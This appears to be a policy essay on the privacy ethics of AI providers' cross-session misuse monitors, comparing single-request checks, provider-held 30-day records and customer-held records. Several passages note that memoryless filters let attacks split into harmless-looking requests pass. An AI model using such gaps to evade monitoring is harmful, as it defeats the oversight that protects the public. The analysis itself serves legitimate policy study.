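Every cross-session monitor takes some privacy from the freight company's administrator to stop an intruder she may never hear of. Whether a provider may do this depends on both how well the monitor works and moral judgements that measurement cannot settle.

### How much harm monitoring prevents

The case for monitoring begins with the harm a single successful attack could do. A break-in at a hospital exposes patients who may never have used an AI model, and a biological attack could kill thousands. Anthropic called its 30-day rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in the risk report that Axios quoted. If the possible harm is large enough, even a small reduction in its probability could justify intruding slightly on the privacy of a great many people.

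However, the monitor itself has to cause the reduction. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, the monitor catches half of those who plan one, and half of those it catches carry on with another company's model. Monitoring then prevents a quarter of such attacks. If the yearly chance of an attack without monitoring is 1 in 250, monitoring saves ten lives a year on average. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves an average of one life every forty years. Nobody knows the true chance well enough to choose between these estimates.

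An appeal to the worst case also sets no limit on monitoring. It would justify keeping everyone's records for ten years as readily as for 30 days, so a provider that relies on it still has to show what each further intrusion adds to detection.

Even with better figures, people would still disagree morally about how to weigh privacy against detection. Slight losses added up across a billion users can make a very large total, but one user's loss seems trivial when compared with one victim's death. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to add up losses or compare them person by person.

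### Whether refusal and monitoring are substitutes

Monitoring might also benefit honest users. OpenAI argues that wider context helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse, and Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter without memory can only be safe against split requests if it withholds answers from everybody. On this argument, honest users give up some privacy and in return get answers that such a filter would have to withhold.

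The exchange works only for some requests. Take the earlier hypothetical, in which 1,000 honest people and five intruders ask the Monday question. Let an answer be worth 1 unit to each honest person, let a break-in cost *L* units, and assume that every intruder who gets an answer succeeds unless the monitor stops him. If the monitor stops a share *d* of them in time, the provider does more good than harm by answering when

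1,000 > 5 × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

Without a monitor, the provider should answer if a break-in would do less than 200 units of harm. With a monitor that stops half the intruders, it can answer if the harm would be less than 400 units. Monitoring therefore replaces refusal only when the harm is between 200 and 400 units, and such a range is wide only if the monitor is effective. A monitor that reacts afterwards cannot replace refusal when the answer is dangerous by itself.

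Providers' practice gives the claim limited support. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with both strict refusals in biology and 30-day data retention, and the retained data may have helped it relax those refusals two months later. But when Anthropic temporarily offered eligible businesses zero data retention, its announcement mentioned no stricter refusals for them and said that none of the new controls changes the model's behaviour. Perhaps Anthropic trusted these customers more. If so, monitoring is not the only alternative to refusals, because a provider can also refuse less when it trusts the customer.

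Users trade privacy for fewer refusals most explicitly in verified access programmes. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme offers fewer refusals but generally requires data retention, and a researcher can weigh the two before she applies. Ordinary users can't tell whether they got anything in return for the privacy they gave up. A provider could show them by publishing its refusal rates on harmless requests before and after it introduced a monitor.

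### Whether reading by a machine is an intrusion

Most users' records never reach a human reviewer, so defenders of monitoring argue that most users lose little. The American judge Richard Posner made this argument in 2005, during a dispute over counterterrorism surveillance, when he claimed that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy." He reasoned that a computer is not a sentient being and that its sifting keeps most private data away from human readers, according to quotations on TeachPrivacy, a blog that criticised him.

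Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replied that a machine analysing personal data breaches privacy if it understands the data, and that if it does not, a human has to complete the analysis and breaches privacy in doing so.

The second half of Müller's dilemma proves less than he wanted, because a human completes the analysis only for the records the machine selects. The first half has become stronger since he wrote. Posner was thinking of programs that search for names and telephone numbers, but a language model that analyzes a user's Monday and Thursday questions together has to infer what the person is trying to do, which at least resembles understanding.

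Philosophers disagree about whether that resemblance matters. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan et al., 2025) distinguishes weak access, which is just acquiring personal information, from strong access, which involves perceiving or understanding it. Strong access affects things people value for their own sake, such as control over how others see them. It may require understanding or consciousness, and Register and colleagues leave open whether machines are capable of it. But weak access can still hurt people, for example when an algorithm uses their data to turn down a mortgage application. *Schrödinger's Robot* (Kerr, 2019) argues that machines already reduce privacy without any human involvement, because they form reliable beliefs about people and can act on those beliefs.

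A Google executive once compared worrying about a computer reading your email to worrying about your dog seeing you naked. In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security researcher Schneier answered that a dog cannot remember the details or tell anyone. He was writing about spy agencies and advertising, but his test separates the designs here fairly well, and a provider can apply it without settling what machines understand. A single-request check that keeps no record of the administrator's question afterward is fairly close to the dog. A cross-session monitor has to store her question, and it is useless unless it can report its conclusions or act on them.

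Schneier also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone looks, since "the very fact that they even could is what makes it surveillance." That is too strong if it equates a remote possibility of access with a reviewer reading a user's messages. But it explains why keys and access rules matter even to people whose records nobody ever opens.

Software has advantages over a human reader because it does not gossip about a user's private life and cannot be bribed. Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill* attributes a version of this argument to David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, and replies that European data protection law is based on the assumption that a human is ultimately in charge of all processing. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, adds that a smarter watcher, human or machine, picks up more and subtler information. Improving a monitor may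 therefore make it more intrusive as well as more accurate.

Müller also concludes that an automated flag does not by itself justify human review, and this holds despite the weakness in his dilemma. When misuse is rare, nearly all flags are wrong, so a flag could justify another automated check but hardly a stranger reading the administrator's sessions.

### Watching everyone, with their agreement

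Critics object that the administrator has done nothing to attract suspicion and can avoid it only by no longer using the service. One answer is that checking everyone is fairer than checking selected users, because nobody has to guess who looks like a criminal. Banks also check everyone's card payments for unusual patterns, but they do this largely to protect the cardholder. A misuse monitor protects the administrator if somebody steals her login, but otherwise it mostly protects other people from harm she might cause.

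Providers' terms are a weak defense for monitoring the administrator, because her employer accepted them and she did not. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) also describes developers' privacy documentation as often unclear. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) found "structural opacity" in chatbot companies' practices, though not widespread abuse. At two or more companies, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once allows the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user had opted out. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li) notes that even ChatGPT's temporary chats are kept for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

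A defender of monitoring can concede that consent does not justify it, because a safety measure that depended on consent would exempt any intruder who withheld it. But the benefits must then justify the monitoring, and the provider can't answer a complaint about weak evidence by pointing to the terms of service.

A provider may also keep the ability to read users' chats after the original reason for it has gone. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a US congressional subcommittee that much of people's protection from surveillance once came from how much work it took to follow one person. He was speaking about governments, on behalf of the digital rights group EFF, but a provider that builds a system to link everyone's sessions removes the same obstacle for itself and for anyone who can compel it to use that system. Demands for data also tend to grow. After the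 Manhattan court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats, the publishers expanded their demand to more than 100 million within three months, according to the second part of Christakis's study, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*.

Benn and Lazar (2021) argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that structural objections like this are stronger than complaints about harm to any one person. They are writing about AI that uses people's data to shape their behaviour, but the point also applies to monitoring. One scan may do the administrator almost no harm, but a society changes considerably when a few companies can search a billion people's questions. Although a provider already handles every prompt and could misuse it today, storing and linking prompts also lets it search past ones. Deletion dates and encryption keys outside the provider's control limit this power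 without relying on its good intentions.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, with different norms for different social settings. Register and colleagues list five parts of such a norm: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the rule that governs its transmission. When a doctor passes a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the information is the same, but the recipient is wrong and the doctor has broken confidentiality.

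The theory gives different results for two of the administrator's questions. On Monday she asked about a weakness in her employer's software. Her company's security team has good reason to know about that, so alerting them fits the norms of her job, which don't involve a reviewer at an AI company. Her question about the nausea tablet is health information, for which her employer is probably the worst recipient and a stranger who doesn't know her name might be preferable. Customer-held storage therefore improves the information flow for the software question and worsens it for the health question, even though both went through the same account.

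A new flow of information can break a norm and still be justified. Nissenbaum first identifies the norms a practice breaks, then considers how breaking them affects the purposes of the setting and wider interests such as public safety. Therapists, for example, keep clients' confidences but should break them if a client poses a significant danger to somebody. This exception supports reporting a serious threat that an AI provider comes across. It gives less support to linking everyone's conversations to look for threats, since therapists don't pool their notes on all clients to look for dangerous ones.

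*Position* (2025) warns against applying the theory to language models by rote, which is difficult partly because chatbots have few settled norms. People use them as search engines, colleagues and diaries, sometimes within the same hour. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Consent and the removal of identifying details affected how appropriate people thought it was to share chat data, while the recipient and the purpose made no significant difference. This suggests that few users would accept monitoring with poor safeguards, even for a good cause. However, the sample was small, and a survey measures what people expect, which isn't always what they should accept.

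### Who had a say

Large businesses could argue about these flows before Anthropic settled them. The company says it consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Help Net Security quotes Scott DePasquale, who leads a group that includes those banks' security chiefs, on what they wanted to define: who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look." Wells Fargo was satisfied with the result, saying, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Pogorelec quotes Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, who called the balance between control and safety critical to wider adoption.

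Someone who asks a chatbot about her debts has as much reason to want answers to DePasquale's questions. Anthropic's account of the consultation mentions no consumer groups or representatives of the employees whose sessions the banks would store. A consumer can't use the banks' system because she lacks storage and security staff, but that doesn't explain why she had no say in how long Anthropic keeps her flagged chats. Mireshghallah and Li call the wider pattern economic discrimination and consider it worst for people in developing countries who depend on free plans.

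Verified access is similarly biased against independent researchers. An institution can discipline its members and answer for them, but no institution vouches for an independent researcher, so she may get more refusals even if she poses no greater risk. A provider could reduce this bias by accepting references from professional bodies or a record of responsibly reported software flaws.

Privacy organisations have taken firm positions, but many concern what happens after a provider has the records. EFF wants companies to minimise the data that police can reach, fight bulk demands in court and warn users before complying. EPIC, another American privacy group, supports barring police from accessing chat logs without a warrant. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canada's AI minister said that "internal review alone is not sufficient", BetaKit reported. The law professor Geist (2026) argued in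 *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for openness about companies' practices instead of more referrals to police. OpenAI's position, quoted in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), was that "we prioritise safety when there’s credible and imminent planning of real-world harm."

That debate is about who outside the company should learn of a flagged chat. It mostly doesn't cover whether the company should link everyone's chats to produce the flag. The businesses have so far done most of the bargaining over that question.

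### Three designs for the freight company

A measure passes a proportionality test if it works, no milder measure would do, and the gain is worth the loss. European law contains a version of this test, but anyone can apply it as a moral test.

| | Single-request checks only | Provider keeps records for 30 days | Customer keeps records, software scans them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Against blunt requests, but it passes both of the intruder's questions | It can link the two questions, and also stolen logins at different companies | It can link the two questions if both came from the freight company, and somebody there must act |
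| Is there a milder means? | No, it is the mildest of the three | For eligible businesses, customer-held records. For others, perhaps a shorter period | Perhaps a shorter period, or memory within a session only |
| Is the gain worth the loss? | The loss is slight, but split attacks get through | Unproven for a uniform rule | Plausibly, if the employer's access is narrow |

Single-request checks are ineffective against misuse split into harmless-looking requests, but the freight company might still reasonably choose them if it has little worth stealing and good alarms of its own.

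Provider-held records are hard to justify if a less intrusive method would work as well, and Anthropic has built an alternative for businesses in which customers hold the records themselves. The remaining argument for provider storage is that it can reveal attacks spread across several customers' logins. If most serious attacks were like that, customer-held storage would not be as effective, and keeping records at the provider for 30 days might be justified. Consumers have no customer-held option, so the less intrusive methods to consider for them are a shorter retention period or linking only sessions on dangerous subjects.

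Customer-held records are the best of the three for a business that can handle alerts. The main privacy loss falls on employees, and it may be smaller than it first appears. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the customer's own staff cannot directly read the stored records, which may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and responses. Abdullahi writes that the security team reviews flagged transcripts, so there must be some way to open those. If the team can open only flagged transcripts, the administrator's employer can't browse her month of questions out of curiosity. Her privacy loss is much greater if the team can open every record, and the design could then fail on the last question in the table.

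### What evidence could settle

Several of these judgements depend on facts that somebody could collect: how many attacks span several customers, how much each extra day of records improves detection, how often honest administrators ask the same pair of questions, and how many attackers go elsewhere after a refusal or a ban.

Other questions would remain matters of judgement however much data were collected. In the earlier example with two independent checks, reviewers read the records of about twelve innocent people for every misuser. Two people can agree on that figure and disagree about whether it is too high. One of them might tolerate it to prevent a biological attack but not to prevent spam. They can also agree on exactly what the software does and disagree about whether being read by software is an intrusion, or about whether a pregnancy becoming known to an employer is worse than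 its becoming known to a distant company.

Where the facts are missing, people also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Those who fear a catastrophe will want monitoring until somebody shows it is unnecessary, and those who fear concentrated power will want the opposite. A practical reason to place the burden on the provider is that it has the traffic, the confirmed cases and the monitor, so it can run the comparisons, whereas the administrator cannot find out whether anyone has linked her sessions.
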